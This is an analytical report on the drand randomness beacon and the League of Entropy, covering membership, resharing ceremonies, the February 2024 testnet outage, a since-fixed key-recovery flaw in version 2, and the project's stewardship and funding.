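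When Automata joined in March 2023, drand called it the 17th member, but Cloudflare's list, which ends with Automata, has 18 names. The counts may differ because only one includes C4DT, a research centre at EPFL, as a separate member.

drand's press page dates Tangle's arrival to July 2024 and those of Lucerne and ZKV to March 2025. On 1 July 2025, Randamu (2025), the company that now maintains drand, announced the university in Chengdu. UPC, in Spain, followed eight days later, according to Randamu (2025).

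Twelve organizations joined between August 2020 and July 2025, a little over two a year. Departures are harder to count. IC3 and ZenGo are missing from Cloudflare's list, which suggests two departures. But 26 organizations had appeared on the lists since August 2020, and drand's partner page gave the membership as 15 in July 2026, which leaves 11 unaccounted for. Some of those 11 may be on the test network and may never have held a production share. The League has therefore lost between two and 11 members in six years, or fewer than two a year.

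The two official counts, 15 and 24, probably measure different things. drand's partner page separates members running production nodes from those on the test network and from alumni. The directory on the League of Entropy's site, which had 24 entries in November 2025, covers organizations with nodes or relays on any of the League's networks, and relays hold no share of the key.

#### Eleven countries

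The League had partners in six countries in August 2020, and the directory of November 2025 covers eleven. Eight of the directory's 24 entries include the United States, six are in Switzerland and three are in China. Singapore and Germany have two each, and the other countries include Chile, South Africa and France.

These countries seem to be where the nodes run, which may differ from where their owners are based. The League of Entropy lists the QRL Foundation's node in the United Kingdom, in a region labelled EU-West-2, Amazon's name for its London data centres. It lists Emerald Onion's node in Fremont, California. The directory lists no node in Spain, although UPC had joined four months earlier. UPC's node may have been somewhere else, or the directory may have been out of date.

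If each of the 24 entries held one share and the threshold were 13, the American and Swiss entries together could sign without anyone else. The three Chinese entries could neither sign on their own nor stop the others from signing. The League doesn't publish a limit on how many shares may be held in one country, and it may not need one for random numbers. Still, it has kept organizations in China and the United States in the same group, at least on some of its networks.

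#### Lists and shares

A public list can include organizations that hold no share of the key. Tierion was on the list of 14 in August 2020 but did not get its nodes into the production network until December. Lists also go out of date. In July 2026 Cloudflare was still serving its list of 18, which omitted every member that joined later. The introduction included with drand's software in 2024 named the University of Illinois as an operator, though the university is on none of the membership lists. It belongs to IC3, so it may have run IC3's node.

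The group file would settle the matter. It lists every node's address and public key, the threshold, and when the current group took over. It contains no secrets, but drand's nodes share it only among themselves. The public gets only the chain information, which consists of the constants that applications store as their root of trust. Neither these constants nor the combined signatures show who the members are.

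The League could publish the group file after every ceremony. Outsiders could then check the file's first commitment against the group public key, and each member could confirm that the entry under its name was correct. The file would show who was supposed to have the new shares, though not who had kept old ones.

### From application to share

An organization applies through an online form or by email, and a current member gets in touch. The applicant then runs a node on the test network until the League considers it ready to "graduate". The members vote, and the newcomer receives a share at the next production ceremony.

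Early test periods could be short. On 29 July 2020 the League tried to add C4DT and DEDIS, the EPFL laboratory where drand began, to the test network. drand's maintenance notice records that the resharing failed. By 4 September the League had scheduled both for the production network, describing them as graduates, so they had spent less than six weeks on the test network. Both received production shares on 23 September, according to drand.

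Tierion took longer. Some nodes had trouble receiving their shares in the September ceremony, and the operators ran it again the same afternoon. After more than three hours they finished without Tierion, which had to wait for the next quarter.

The League holds at least some of its votes on Slack. When the drand team left Protocol Labs to form Randamu, *Announcing Randamu!* promised the members a vote in a channel set aside for governance. A vote there changes who holds the key only if the leader of the next ceremony proposes a group that matches the result and the other operators accept it.

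Version 2 of drand makes it harder for a leader to drop someone quietly. According to *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024), each node checks that a proposal accounts for every node of the previous epoch and that the members' signatures are correct. A leader who wants to remove a member therefore has to list it as leaving, where the other members can see it.

Removal otherwise works in the same way as admission. The July 2020 ceremony that failed to bring in C4DT was also meant to remove Emerald Onion and UCL from the test network. Members have also stopped taking part without leaving. cLabs, the company behind the Celo blockchain, missed a test-network ceremony in January 2024, and its node then lost contact with the others because it was running old software. By late February cLabs had not upgraded or, in McClurg's words, responded "materially". An inactive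 member still counts towards n until the next successful resharing, so the group can lose one fewer node than its member list suggests.

### How often the members reshared

drand's quarterly routine of votes and admissions held for two quarters in 2020, though not smoothly. On 9 December 2020 the operators tried to expand the production network from 18 nodes to 22, with a threshold of 12. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) reports that a bug stopped them but that the beacon kept running. They tried again a week later, and the second notice, also titled *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020), marks the work complete after 37 minutes. The network now had ten spare nodes, compared with four in July.

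The expansion involved only two organizations, QRL and Tierion, so at least one of them added more than one node. The network had also grown from nine nodes in July to 18 by early December, although the named additions (C4DT, DEDIS and a third node from Protocol Labs) would have brought it only to 12. Either members were running several nodes each or there was another ceremony that autumn.

Evidence for the next two years is mostly indirect. The four members who joined in 2022 needed at least one ceremony to receive shares, and drand's developers built a dashboard that year to monitor nodes before, during and after a resharing. Neither fact shows that the members reshared every three months.

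In 2023 the League may have held too many resharing ceremonies. It now had several networks, each with its own key, and the members had to reshare each key separately. It also used resharing to shrink a group, planning to cut fastnet from 21 nodes to 14, with a threshold of eight, and then to remove another three in November, according to drand's *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability of our brand new quicknet* (2023). By February 2024, McClurg was describing "ceremony fatigue" among the members. That month, an attempt to run a resharing for the main group on the test network failed, after nine months without one.

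The ceremonies tired the operators because everyone had to be online at once. The operators were spread from the Americas to Asia, so whatever the hour, some had to get up very early or stay up past midnight. A few absences could spoil the result, and the members had to repeat the ceremony for each network. Version 2 lets a ceremony stay open for up to a week, so operators can join when it suits them. In September 2024 the League used this feature to create a new key on the test network. drand's *Testnet* (2024) announced that the ceremony would run over the next week, but marked the maintenance complete about three hours later.

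The funding milestones on Karma show that the maintainers planned one resharing ceremony for each quarter of 2026 and now had funding for them. A quarterly schedule kept since the summer of 2020 would total 26 ceremonies by the end of 2026. The dated notices confirm two successful production resharings, both in 2020. Members who joined later imply that there were more, but not how many. Nobody can count the rest from the beacon's output, because it looks the same before and after a resharing.

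## The failed ceremony of February 2024 and the uptime record

A threshold network keeps signing as long as t nodes work, so its members can neglect resharing for a long time before anyone outside notices. The League's members went nine months without resharing on their main test network. On 21 February 2024 they tried to upgrade the nodes and reshare the key. The upgrade stopped the beacon for about 45 minutes, and then the resharing failed.

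Nobody's money depended on the test network, which exists so that such failures can happen there first. McClurg, one of drand's maintainers, published a detailed account of the day. Romailler's *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* follows it almost point by point, so the two are effectively one source.

### From twelve nodes to eight

The May 2023 ceremony involved 12 nodes and set a threshold of seven, which should have left five spare nodes. By February 2024 there was one. McClurg explains what happened to the other four:

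- **DIA and IPFSForce** never completed the May ceremony. The software had known bugs that struck unpredictably, and they hit these two nodes.
- **cLabs** lost contact, as described earlier, after missing the ceremony of 10 January 2024. The other members had moved one of the test networks to version 2 of drand, which could not connect to the old version on cLabs' node.
- **KEN Labs** had a new employee who ran the wrong command while preparing for the January ceremony. It overwrote the long-term key pair that identifies the node to the others. The company also had trouble with the server in front of its node.

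All four of these nodes dropped out because of a ceremony or the upgrade that went with it, not because of a power cut or a broken disk. drand's maintainers expect operators to look at the list of nodes that finished a ceremony and decide whether to run it again. In May 2023 the list would have shown ten of the 12 nodes, and the members carried on without the other two.

A simple calculation shows how much the lost nodes mattered. Suppose each remaining node is up 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that more than n − t nodes are down at once is then

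P(stop) = sum, for k from n − t + 1 to n, of C(n, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(n−k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of n. With eight nodes and a threshold of seven, the network runs only if all eight are up or exactly one is down, so

P(stop) = 1 − 0.9^8 − 8 · 0.1 · 0.9^7 = 1 − 0.430 − 0.383 = 0.187

| Nodes left | Spare nodes | Chance that the network is down | Expected downtime in a year |
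|---|---|---|---|
| 12, as planned | 5 | 0.05% | 5 hours |
| 10, without DIA and IPFSForce | 3 | 1.3% | 5 days |
| 9, without cLabs | 2 | 5.3% | 19 days |
| 8, without KEN Labs | 1 | 18.7% | 68 days |

Losing a third of the nodes made the expected downtime about 345 times longer. Most of that increase came from the last two losses, when the network still looked healthy from outside.

Ninety per cent uptime is a pessimistic figure for a server. If each of the eight nodes were up 99% of the time, too few would be up to meet the threshold for about one day a year. McClurg reports no stoppage in the six weeks between the January ceremony and the February upgrade, so the eight remaining nodes were probably reliable enough.

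Resharing would have restored the spare nodes, but it too needed seven of the old nodes. The members also wanted to hold the ceremony on version 2, so they had to upgrade every node first, while the network was at its weakest.

### The upgrade

drand nodes encrypt their connections with TLS, the standard that protects most web traffic. Earlier versions of the software could handle TLS themselves. The new test version, 2.0.2, left that job to a reverse proxy, a server that each member runs in front of its node. The developers had also added a fallback that let nodes connect without encryption, because it made their automated tests easier to run.

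Protocol Labs upgraded its own nodes first, with no apparent problems. IPFSForce then could not start its node because it had skipped some intermediate versions, one of which would have added a missing field to its key file. The developers quickly released version 2.0.3 to deal with this.

As more members upgraded, Automata reported errors when connecting to some nodes. The drand team had seen the same error before from members with badly configured proxies, and Automata used the same kind of proxy, so the team started debugging Automata's setup. The error went away after they restarted their own nodes, and they assumed stale connections had caused it.

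The error came back on other nodes, and restarts stopped helping. Soon too few partial signatures were getting through. The nodes may all have been running, because bad connections can stop a threshold network just as crashed servers can. To complete a round, a node has to collect seven partial signatures, including its own, so in a network of eight it can lose contact with only one other node. Occasionally a node collected seven and completed a round, but this happened too rarely for the network to catch up.

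The team found the cause while helping DIA with an unrelated problem. They noticed that their nodes were connecting to DIA's without encryption. Logs from QRL then showed that its node had fallen back to unencrypted connections with every other node. Some nodes were sending encrypted data to nodes that expected unencrypted data, and others did the reverse. The developers released version 2.0.4, and the network recovered as members installed it.

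Three of the test networks had stopped. Judging by its name, one of them produces a round every three seconds, so it had about 900 rounds to make up. A fourth stayed fairly stable.

McClurg writes that the unencrypted connections were not a security problem because drand signs and verifies everything. That is true for forgery, but according to drand's security model, an eavesdropper who can read the traffic of enough nodes could work out a random value slightly before the nodes do. The head start is at most half the round-trip time of the slowest connection, so it hardly matters unless someone accepts bets until the last moment.

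#### Faults that nodes share

The table above assumes that nodes fail independently. On 21 February, the nodes all installed the same faulty software within a few hours. Most of the risk for a well-staffed group comes from events like that.

If a fault took down every node at once 1% of the time, on top of the independent failures, the chance that the full group of 12 is down would rise from 0.05% to 1.05%, a roughly 20-fold increase. For the group of eight, it would rise only from 18.7% to 19.5%. Adding more nodes would not reduce the shared 1%.

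Spare nodes help if members upgrade in batches. With five spare nodes, five members can install a bad version while the other seven keep signing, but with only one spare, a second bad installation stops the network. The largest batch that can upgrade safely therefore equals the number of spare nodes, which was one on 21 February.

After the outage, the drand team said it would have members upgrade more gradually before a ceremony, so that problems would appear sooner. Gradual upgrades require old and new versions to work together for longer, but cLabs had lost contact because the two were incompatible.

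### A ceremony that could not restart

Once the network had caught up, the drand team, acting as leader, tried to draw up a proposal for the new group, but the software returned an error.

Version 2 had changed how nodes sign their public keys, so the leader's node had to fetch a new signature from each node in the next group. By mistake, it also tried to fetch one from every node that was leaving, and stopped if any of them didn't respond. Members often remove a node because it has stopped responding, so the bug made resharing hardest in one of the main cases it was meant for.

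The team patched only the leader's node, to spare the others another update, and sent out the proposal. An error came back immediately. Another node had tried to pass the proposal on, and a recipient had rejected the leader's signature as invalid. The leader's database recorded the proposal as successful, but the team didn't know what the other nodes had recorded.

It was past midnight for the operators in Asia. The team decided to abort and try again, which the leader can do without anyone's consent. McClurg later thought aborting was probably a mistake. Nodes pass proposals on only as a backup, in case the leader cannot reach someone directly. If the team had asked each operator to run a status command, they might have found that everyone had the proposal and the ceremony could continue.

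The abort exposed another bug. Each node keeps two records, one of the last successful ceremony and one of the most recent attempt. When a new proposal arrives, the node should compare the proposed list of members with the list from the last successful ceremony, to make sure no member is missing. After an abort, the software compared it with the list from the aborted attempt instead. The leader's node therefore rejected its own new proposal, and the other nodes would have rejected it too.

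Every operator now had to stop their node, delete the record of the attempt and restart. Some operators had no more time, so the team cancelled the ceremony. The network went back to running with one spare node.

It was the second aborted ceremony in a row on the way to version 2. McClurg apologized to the members for wasting their time. They were already weary after many ceremonies in late 2023, and he called the odd hours "not sustainable long term". The members were volunteers and could stop turning up. Every handover needs a threshold of old holders, so losing too many tired operators could endanger the key as well as delay the schedule.

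### What version 2 changed

Version 2 separates agreeing on the new group from running the protocol, which version 1 combined in one sitting. drand's *Command-line tools* sets out the steps for a resharing:

1. The leader lists the nodes that will join, remain or leave. The software fetches their public keys and writes a proposal file that people can inspect.
2. The leader sends out the proposal with a threshold and a deadline. The default deadline is 24 hours, so a ceremony that stays open for a week needs a different setting.
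3. Operators of remaining nodes accept or reject the proposal. Operators of new nodes run a command to join.
4. The leader reviews the answers and either starts the protocol or aborts.

The leader may go ahead with the ceremony even after several nodes reject the proposal. drand's code documentation advises a leader who receives a rejection to abort and suggest new terms, but does not require it. A node that the leader has listed as leaving can neither accept nor reject. The limits on the leader are that at least t old nodes must deal shares and that the software refuses certain proposals. For example, the new group cannot have fewer nodes than the old threshold, and the leader cannot hand over the key and leave in the same ceremony.

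Only the wait before the protocol starts is asynchronous. Once the leader starts it, the nodes exchange shares in timed phases as before, and a slow node can still miss getting its share. The change lets operators sleep through the ceremony, but they have to find out afterwards whether their node got its share. According to the documentation, operators whose node records a failure should check whether the whole ceremony failed or only their own node did, and then reset the node by hand. If nobody checks, a group can still lose two nodes in a ceremony and carry on, as this one did in May 2023.

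The longer deadline would have let the team leave the proposal open overnight on 21 February and ask the operators in Asia what their nodes had recorded. A longer deadline would not have prevented the outage, which the upgrade caused.

Other changes address particular mistakes of that day:

- After an abort, nodes go back to the last successful ceremony, and the next proposal reuses the aborted attempt's epoch number.
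- drand assumes that connections between nodes use TLS. Anyone who wants unencrypted connections has to compile a special version of the program.
- An operator must confirm before overwriting a node's key pair.

McClurg also concluded, too late for version 2, that the team should have made many small releases instead of one large one. In *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, McClurg (2025) dates most of the rewriting to between 2022 and mid-2023 and describes a review of 70,000 lines of code. The team released version 2 in June 2024 with a serious security flaw, which a member reported the following February. McClurg says there will be no more rewrites on this scale, mainly because drand now has all the features its developers planned.

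#### Reaching production

The team planned to be more cautious with the production network. Before moving it to version 2, they would hold a ceremony there on version 1.5.9 to make sure every member had gone through the intermediate upgrades. IPFSForce had skipped those upgrades, which caused its trouble on the test network.

Version 2 was running on production nodes by 25 September 2024. drand's *Mainnet* (2024), a maintenance notice, records an update of "our 3 mainnet nodes" to version 2.0.4. The update took 20 minutes, and the team's own tools reported no downtime. By February 2025 the League's other members were evidently using version 2 as well, because the maintainers were sending them a fix for it.

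There is little public evidence of how asynchronous ceremonies have gone. drand marked the September 2024 key generation complete on its first day, which means either that everyone responded quickly or that the maintainers closed the notice before the ceremony was over. The 2026 milestones on Karma describe planned work and give no results. No dated log shows a production resharing on version 2, how many members answered the proposal, or how many nodes dropped out.

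### Production's record

In February 2024, McClurg reassured readers by citing the production network's "100% uptime". The main production beacon was scheduled to publish about 3.8 million rounds between the relaunch of 22 July 2020 and the test network's outage.

The claim is plausible. If each node were up only 90% of the time and failures were independent, the same calculation as before gives about 78 seconds of downtime a year for the production group of late 2020 (22 nodes, threshold 12). The beacon also kept running through the troubled production ceremonies of September and December 2020, according to drand's maintenance logs. The test network stopped because of a bad upgrade when it had only one spare node, and there is no sign that production ever faced both at once.

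But outsiders cannot verify the claim from the beacon's output, because the nodes produce any missed rounds later and the signatures don't record when they were made. drand's deployment guide still says that a network that goes down after round 10 and resumes at round 20 will have a visible gap, but this description appears to predate the 2020 catch-up feature. Outsiders can prove that a round was late only if someone recorded when it arrived.

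Filecoin may provide a partial check on the beacon's uptime record, because a long stoppage of the beacon should have left a gap in Filecoin's blocks. But a disruption on Filecoin doesn't prove that the beacon stopped. Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024) describes many nodes that stopped following the blockchain because they could not verify drand's values, and Filecoin's developers prepared the patches.

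#### What the status page measures

On 28 February 2026, drand's public status page showed 100.0% uptime for the previous 90 days and no incidents in the previous two weeks. The page tracks whether each of three nodes has a working public interface and whether it supplies "fresh randomness", which presumably means a recent round.

All three nodes belong to Protocol Labs. Randamu maintains both the nodes and the software, so the page is one team's report on its own service. But if even one node has a fresh value with a valid signature, at least t shares took part, so watching a single honest node is enough to tell whether the beacon is running.

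The page doesn't show how close the network is to stopping. It would show the same 100.0% with ten spare nodes or with one. The test network would have passed this kind of check on the morning of 21 February 2024, after losing four of its five spares.

The League has better information internally. drand's guide for operators asks every member to monitor its nodes, report their status to the collective page, and publish measurements of delays between nodes, but the public page lists only Protocol Labs. Publishing the number of working nodes alongside the threshold would be more useful to anyone who depends on the beacon, although an attacker could also use it to work out how many more nodes to disable.

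#### A working beacon and a stale relay

Most users depend on relays, which can fail while the beacon runs normally. McClurg put the traffic at more than a billion requests a month.

drand's *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses* (2024) describes an example from 4 December 2024. Users who asked a relay for the latest round sometimes received an older one. The relay's proxy was storing old answers, because the software had not told it how long to keep them. The team announced the problem at 10:56 UTC and declared it solved at 18:22. All that time, users could still get any round by asking for it by number.

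The old values had valid signatures, so checking the signature would not have revealed the problem. A lottery that requested the latest value could have drawn its winner with a number that was already public. An application can avoid this by calculating the round it needs from the current time and requesting that round, as Filecoin's software does.

Relays can also lag during routine work. According to the September 2024 maintenance notice, values might arrive late on Protocol Labs' relays for about a minute, but other members' relays would be unaffected. The late rounds in the 2026 audit experiment may have had a similar cause, but its measurements don't establish whether the nodes signed late or the relay was slow to pass the value on. Telling which happened would require arrival times from several members' nodes as well as from the relay.

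## One codebase and one steward, 2024 to 2026

The February 2024 outage came from a fault in software that all members had installed on their test nodes. Version 2 of drand also contained a worse fault, which reached the production network. It would have let a single member take the whole key without breaking the cryptography.

### The key recovery flaw

On 18 February 2025 an engineer at StorSwift, a League member that also maintains Filecoin software, reported a possible vulnerability in drand. McClurg explains the problem in terms of the three ports on which a node listens:

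- The public port gives random values to anyone who asks.
- The private port takes messages from other members' nodes, and a firewall should block everyone else.
- The local port takes commands from the node's own operator, and nothing outside the machine should be able to reach it.

Version 1 had separate interfaces for the operator and for other nodes. Version 2 sorted the messages for a ceremony into commands from the operator and packets from other nodes, but a single service handled both. If that service had listened on the local port, the nodes could not have exchanged messages during a ceremony. The developers put it on the private port, which other nodes could reach. Their tests passed, but one member's node could now send commands to another member's node, which executed them as if they came from its own operator.

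The flaw, which McClurg called "THE WORST KIND OF BAD", would have let a rogue member propose a resharing that removed some of the others, then accept the new terms on behalf of the rest. By repeating this, the member could have lowered the threshold until its own nodes were enough to recover the secret key. The rule that at least t old nodes must deal shares would not have prevented this, because those nodes would have taken part without their operators' knowledge.

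Randamu released version 2.1.0 the next day and began rolling it out to the members. The new version accepts operators' commands only on the local port, while messages between nodes stay on the private port.

The flaw had been in the released software for eight months, since June 2024, but production was exposed for less time. Protocol Labs' production nodes were running version 2 by 25 September 2024, almost five months before the fix, but there is no public date for the other members' upgrades. McClurg doesn't say when the last member installed version 2.1.0.

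Outsiders could not have used the flaw directly, because a properly configured firewall admits only the members' addresses. But someone who broke into one member's node would have been inside the firewall, and drand's security model assumes that some members may be malicious.

### Why the maintainers think nobody used it

McClurg argues that an attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious to many stakeholders". This is persuasive for a network with attentive operators. The attacker would have had to remove working nodes, and their owners would have seen them drop out of the group. The remaining nodes would also have recorded ceremonies that nobody had scheduled.

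This is still an argument about what people would have noticed. McClurg doesn't mention anyone checking the nodes' records to confirm it. An operator could easily do so by comparing a node's current epoch number with the ceremonies the members remember holding, but outsiders can't.

The maintainers' judgment matters because nobody can undo the theft of a whole key. Resharing would not help, since the thief would no longer need shares. As long as verifiers trusted the same group public key, the thief could compute every future random value and open time-locked messages early. The League kept its key after the flaw, so its users depend on the maintainers being right.

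### How it got past the reviewers

Version 2 was released with reasonable care by the usual standards. McClurg says that reviewers read every line of the change and that auditors checked the new cryptography. The developers also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed or random input to make it fail. Neither the audit nor the fuzzing exposed the flaw, because the cryptography was correct and a node doesn't crash when it obeys a well-formed command from the wrong sender. To see the flaw, a reviewer had to connect the list of messages in one part of the 70,000 lines of code with the choice of port in another.

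Both of version 2's serious faults arose when the developers adapted the software to its automated tests. They added the unencrypted fallback that caused the 2024 outage because it made testing easier, and they chose the private port because it made the tests pass. The tests evidently checked that a ceremony succeeded when the nodes cooperated. A test checking that one node could not command another would have exposed the port flaw before release.

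The published audits did not rule it out either. Sigma Prime's report, which Filecoin's *Audit Reports* dates to 9 August 2020, covered drand's main code and two of its cryptographic libraries. The auditors found 14 issues, from low to high risk, and the developers resolved them all. But the report came nearly four years before version 2. Kudelski Security's *Audit of drand Timelock Encryption* (2023) examined the tools that encrypt messages to a future round, which are separate from the node software. Kudelski Security is also a founding member of the League, so it was not a complete outsider.

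drand's *About* also lists a vulnerability audit and fuzzing report from December 2023, with the Filecoin Foundation as the partner. By then the developers had written most of version 2, but it is not clear which version the auditors examined. Either they missed the flaw or they were looking at older code.

McClurg hoped to raise money for more audits and invited readers to finance one. The maintainers also wanted a bug bounty fund, which would pay people who report flaws, but hadn't been able to set one up. The StorSwift engineer reported the worst flaw in drand's history without the incentive of a bounty.

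### What identical software does to a threshold

The League's members all ran the same software. An attacker who broke into their nodes one at a time would need a threshold of them, and each break-in would take separate work. In 2020 David Dias, who had led the drand team at Protocol Labs, said that in a drand network "there is no single point of failure", which was a fair description of the nodes but not of the software.

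A rough calculation shows how much protection the flaw removed. Take the production group of late 2020, with 22 nodes and a threshold of 12, and suppose that each node has a 5% chance of falling under an attacker's control in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least 12 do so is

P = sum, for k from 12 to 22, of C(22, k) · 0.05^k · 0.95^(22−k)

or about 1 in 10 billion. With the flaw, the attacker needed only one node, and the chance of getting at least one is

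P = 1 − 0.95^22 = 0.68

The 5% is arbitrary, but any plausible value gives a similar contrast. The flaw also meant that a larger membership raised the risk instead of lowering it. The second formula gives 0.37 for the nine nodes of July 2020, so admitting more members would have nearly doubled the risk.

Other distributed systems have the same problem. A Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol keeps a group of computers in agreement even if some behave maliciously, and typically needs 3f + 1 computers to withstand f bad ones. *PatchyBFT* (2026) points out that this guarantee requires implementations that fail independently. Otherwise, an attacker could easily compromise more than f computers by using one bug against all of them.

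The classic remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification. *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (2024) explains that programs written by different teams, or in different languages, are less likely to fail in the same way. The method is expensive, and according to *PatchyBFT* people rarely use it. It is also less effective than it sounds, because separately written programs can still fail together, as they did in an experiment by Knight and Leveson cited in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026).

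Even if separate programs did fail independently, the League would need more than two. With 22 nodes and a threshold of 12, two programs could run on 11 nodes each. A bug that crashed either program would then stop the beacon, because only 11 nodes would be left. A flaw that exposed every share on one program would leave an attacker needing just one share from the other. No split between two programs would let the beacon survive a crash of either one, because drand's threshold is always above half the nodes. Three programs, on eight, seven and seven nodes, would solve both problems. A crash of the largest group would leave 14 nodes, and a flaw in its program would expose only eight shares.

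#### The Rust implementation

The League has one main program, written in Go, and an early version of a second. The second, StorSwift's *Drand-rs*, was written by the engineer who found the flaw. It is in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors by design. *Drand-rs* can join ceremonies and sign rounds alongside Go nodes, and in the engineer's own tests it downloaded 100,000 past rounds about three times as fast as the Go program.

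The Rust version is still in beta. StorSwift advises against using it on the production network until somebody has audited it, although the company's published measurements come partly from its own production node. The Rust version cannot lead a ceremony, and StorSwift doesn't plan to add that feature, so if every member switched to Rust, the group could keep signing but would need at least one Go node to reshare its key.

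The Rust node's author took the details of the protocol from the Go program, so both could share a design mistake. But the Rust node might have avoided a mistake like the one in version 2. It had to understand the same messages to be compatible, but its author could have made it refuse commands from another machine.

So far, the main benefit of the second implementation has come from the work of writing it. McClurg says the engineer found the flaw by studying drand's specification and Go code closely enough to reproduce them. A second implementation on one or two nodes does almost nothing for the threshold, but writing it gave the League an expert reader who had not written the original and did not work for its maintainer.

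### From Protocol Labs to Randamu

The organization that maintains the program is also the League's steward, which coordinates its members. Protocol Labs filled both roles for four years before spinning off its drand team in 2024 as a private company, Randamu. At the time, Protocol Labs was splitting into a network of independent companies, which already numbered close to a hundred. Randamu seems to have been taking shape for some time, since it joined a start-up founders' programme in September 2023, according to drand's list of press coverage.

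In their announcement, Romailler and colleagues, three co-founders and an engineer, told members to expect little immediate change. Randamu would maintain drand, look after the League's operations and run Protocol Labs' nodes on its behalf. They didn't expect members to object. The result of the promised vote does not appear to be public.

The members would have had little choice in any case. Protocol Labs had already decided to let the team go, and few people outside the team knew the software well. If the members had voted against Randamu, they would have had to find someone else to maintain it. They did keep the power that the cryptography gives them, because a new steward cannot reshare the key without a threshold of the existing shares.

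The change also brought in commercial interests. Protocol Labs had paid for drand because its own blockchain needed it. Randamu was a young company with a growing list of threshold cryptography products, some of which used drand. It suggested that League members might become business partners. Such a company has good reason to keep the beacon reliable, because its reputation depends on the beacon, but it also has to spend time on work that earns money.

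#### The Threshold Association

On 19 May 2025 Randamu (2025) announced the Threshold Association, a non-profit in Zug, Switzerland. Randamu presented it as a neutral successor to the League's informal governance that would cover more than random numbers. Working groups would publish standards, operator councils would certify the reliability and security of nodes, and committees would award grants.

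The Association would also oversee a new crypto token, $DCIPHER, which would reward operators for running their nodes securely and behaving honestly. Randamu planned the token for a broader network called dcipher and for threshold groups in general. The League's members have never received such payments. A token could pay for the staff time that volunteers now give, but the same body would then certify operators and set their rewards.

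A certification council could help with several weaknesses in the League's record by checking that members upgrade on time, that no organization has too many nodes, and, as far as anyone can, that members have deleted old shares. There is no public sign that the councils have started work, and the announcement names no board or founding members apart from Randamu. A vice-president of StorSwift, a League member, supported the plan.

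The division of work between Randamu and the Association is unclear. The Association says on its website that it operates the League and maintains drand. Yet seven weeks after the launch, Randamu still described itself as drand's steward, and its entry on the League of Entropy site describes the company as leading the project. Most likely, the Association is the formal home and Randamu's staff do the work. If so, the League has gained a legal body but not a second team.

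### How many organizations make a threshold

Some members run several nodes, so fewer than 12 organizations can reach the threshold of 12 shares. Thieves exploited a similar concentration of keys when they robbed the Ronin blockchain bridge in 2022.

The League doesn't publish how many nodes each member runs, but the maintenance logs give enough for an estimate of the production group of December 2020:

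| Organization | Nodes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol Labs | 3 | It entered two in July 2020 and added another in September |
| EPFL | 2 | DEDIS and C4DT, both part of EPFL, joined as separate members |
| QRL and Tierion | 4 between them | The group grew from 18 to 22 when they joined |
| Kudelski Security | 3, if its three sources of randomness were nodes | The company's statement in August 2020 |

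These five organizations would have had 12 shares, exactly the threshold. If Kudelski Security had only one node, at most seven organizations would have been needed. Both figures are well below 12, though a secret agreement among that many organizations would still be difficult.

The concentration may have eased since then. Fastnet, the production network that the League closed in 2023, had 21 nodes and a threshold of 11 when the League had 17 or 18 organizations. If each organization ran at least one node, three or four nodes were extras, and Protocol Labs ran two of those. On those figures, about seven organizations together could have reached the threshold. No similar estimate is possible for 2026 because the League has not published the current number of production nodes.

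Separate members can also share a location. League of Entropy's *EPFL C4DT* lists C4DT's node in Lausanne, hosted by Switch, the network provider for Swiss universities. League of Entropy lists the DEDIS node in the same city. Different staff may run the two machines, but one university's management could order both switched off.

Randamu runs Protocol Labs' three production nodes and also has its own entry, in Zürich, in the League's directory. If that entry represents another node with a share, the same small team controls four. That is far below any threshold the League has used in recent years, but no other organization is known to control as many now, and Randamu's team also writes the software that every member runs.

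### What the work costs

Filecoin's public grants for 2026 give the clearest view of the steward's budget. On 3 March, *Filecoin ProPGF Batch 2 (General Track)* (Rekhan and Daniels, 2026) announced $120,000 for the drand team. In August, Filecoin (2026) committed another $31,000 through December for high-availability relays and quarterly resharing.

The two grants may overlap, since the quarterly milestones Karma lists under the March grant also include relays and resharing. The March grant works out to $30,000 a quarter, and the August grant is worth about one more quarter. Together they total $151,000, which might pay for one experienced engineer and some servers. Randamu may add money from its other business, but it publishes no figures.

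Filecoin lists randomness, which the beacon supplies, among the functions its network cannot do without, each of which must always have at least one healthy implementation. In the same August round it gave $150,000 to documentation. A reliable beacon may be cheap to run, and the grants committee said it had deliberately separated maintenance from research. But neither grant announcement mentions a security audit or a bug bounty for drand.

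Filecoin also does not apply its own policy on software diversity to the beacon. It wants several independent programs for running a Filecoin node, and in two grant rounds in 2026 it gave $756,000 to one of them, Forest, and $300,000 to another, Venus. StorSwift received $78,000 in the March round for two other Filecoin projects. Neither round included a grant for StorSwift's Rust version of drand, although a flaw in the Go version could halt Filecoin whichever node program its users run.

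The grants come from the Protocol Labs Filecoin Impact Fund, so the steward still depends on money connected with its former owner. The grants run out at the end of December 2026. Filecoin plans to replace its general funding rounds with separate programmes for different kinds of work, including core infrastructure, but it has not announced any money for drand in 2027.

Members pay their own costs. The drand project expects each of them to design and run a system that can withstand targeted attacks without outside help. The micro-sized server that runs a node is cheap, but drand's operators' guide also calls for a separate gateway machine for administrators, dedicated machines for the firewall and proxy, and logs stored elsewhere. Someone also has to maintain all this and attend ceremonies. No member has published what it spends, and the total across 15 organizations could easily exceed the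 steward's grants.

### What depends on the steward

Randamu almost certainly still maintains drand at the end of 2026. Filecoin named it as the recipient of the August grant, which runs through December, and the Association's competing claim probably refers to the same people. The main repository was still being updated on 29 October 2025, when drand had 72 open issues.

If Randamu closed, the beacon would keep running because the other members' nodes would go on signing, and anyone could legally continue developing the software under its open-source licences. Users would first notice the loss at the relays. *Developer*, a 2024 page from drand, lists five public web addresses and three relays for peer-to-peer messaging. Three of the web addresses and all three messaging relays belong to the Protocol Labs nodes that Randamu runs. Cloudflare's relay and one other would have to take on the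 web traffic.

The group itself would deteriorate more slowly. Someone else would have to propose ceremonies, persuade tired operators to take part and notice when nodes dropped out. The test network lost four of its five spare nodes in nine months even with a steward, so a production group without one might have a year or two before it became fragile. Its members could use that time to appoint a successor, if they realized it was limited and someone agreed to pay.

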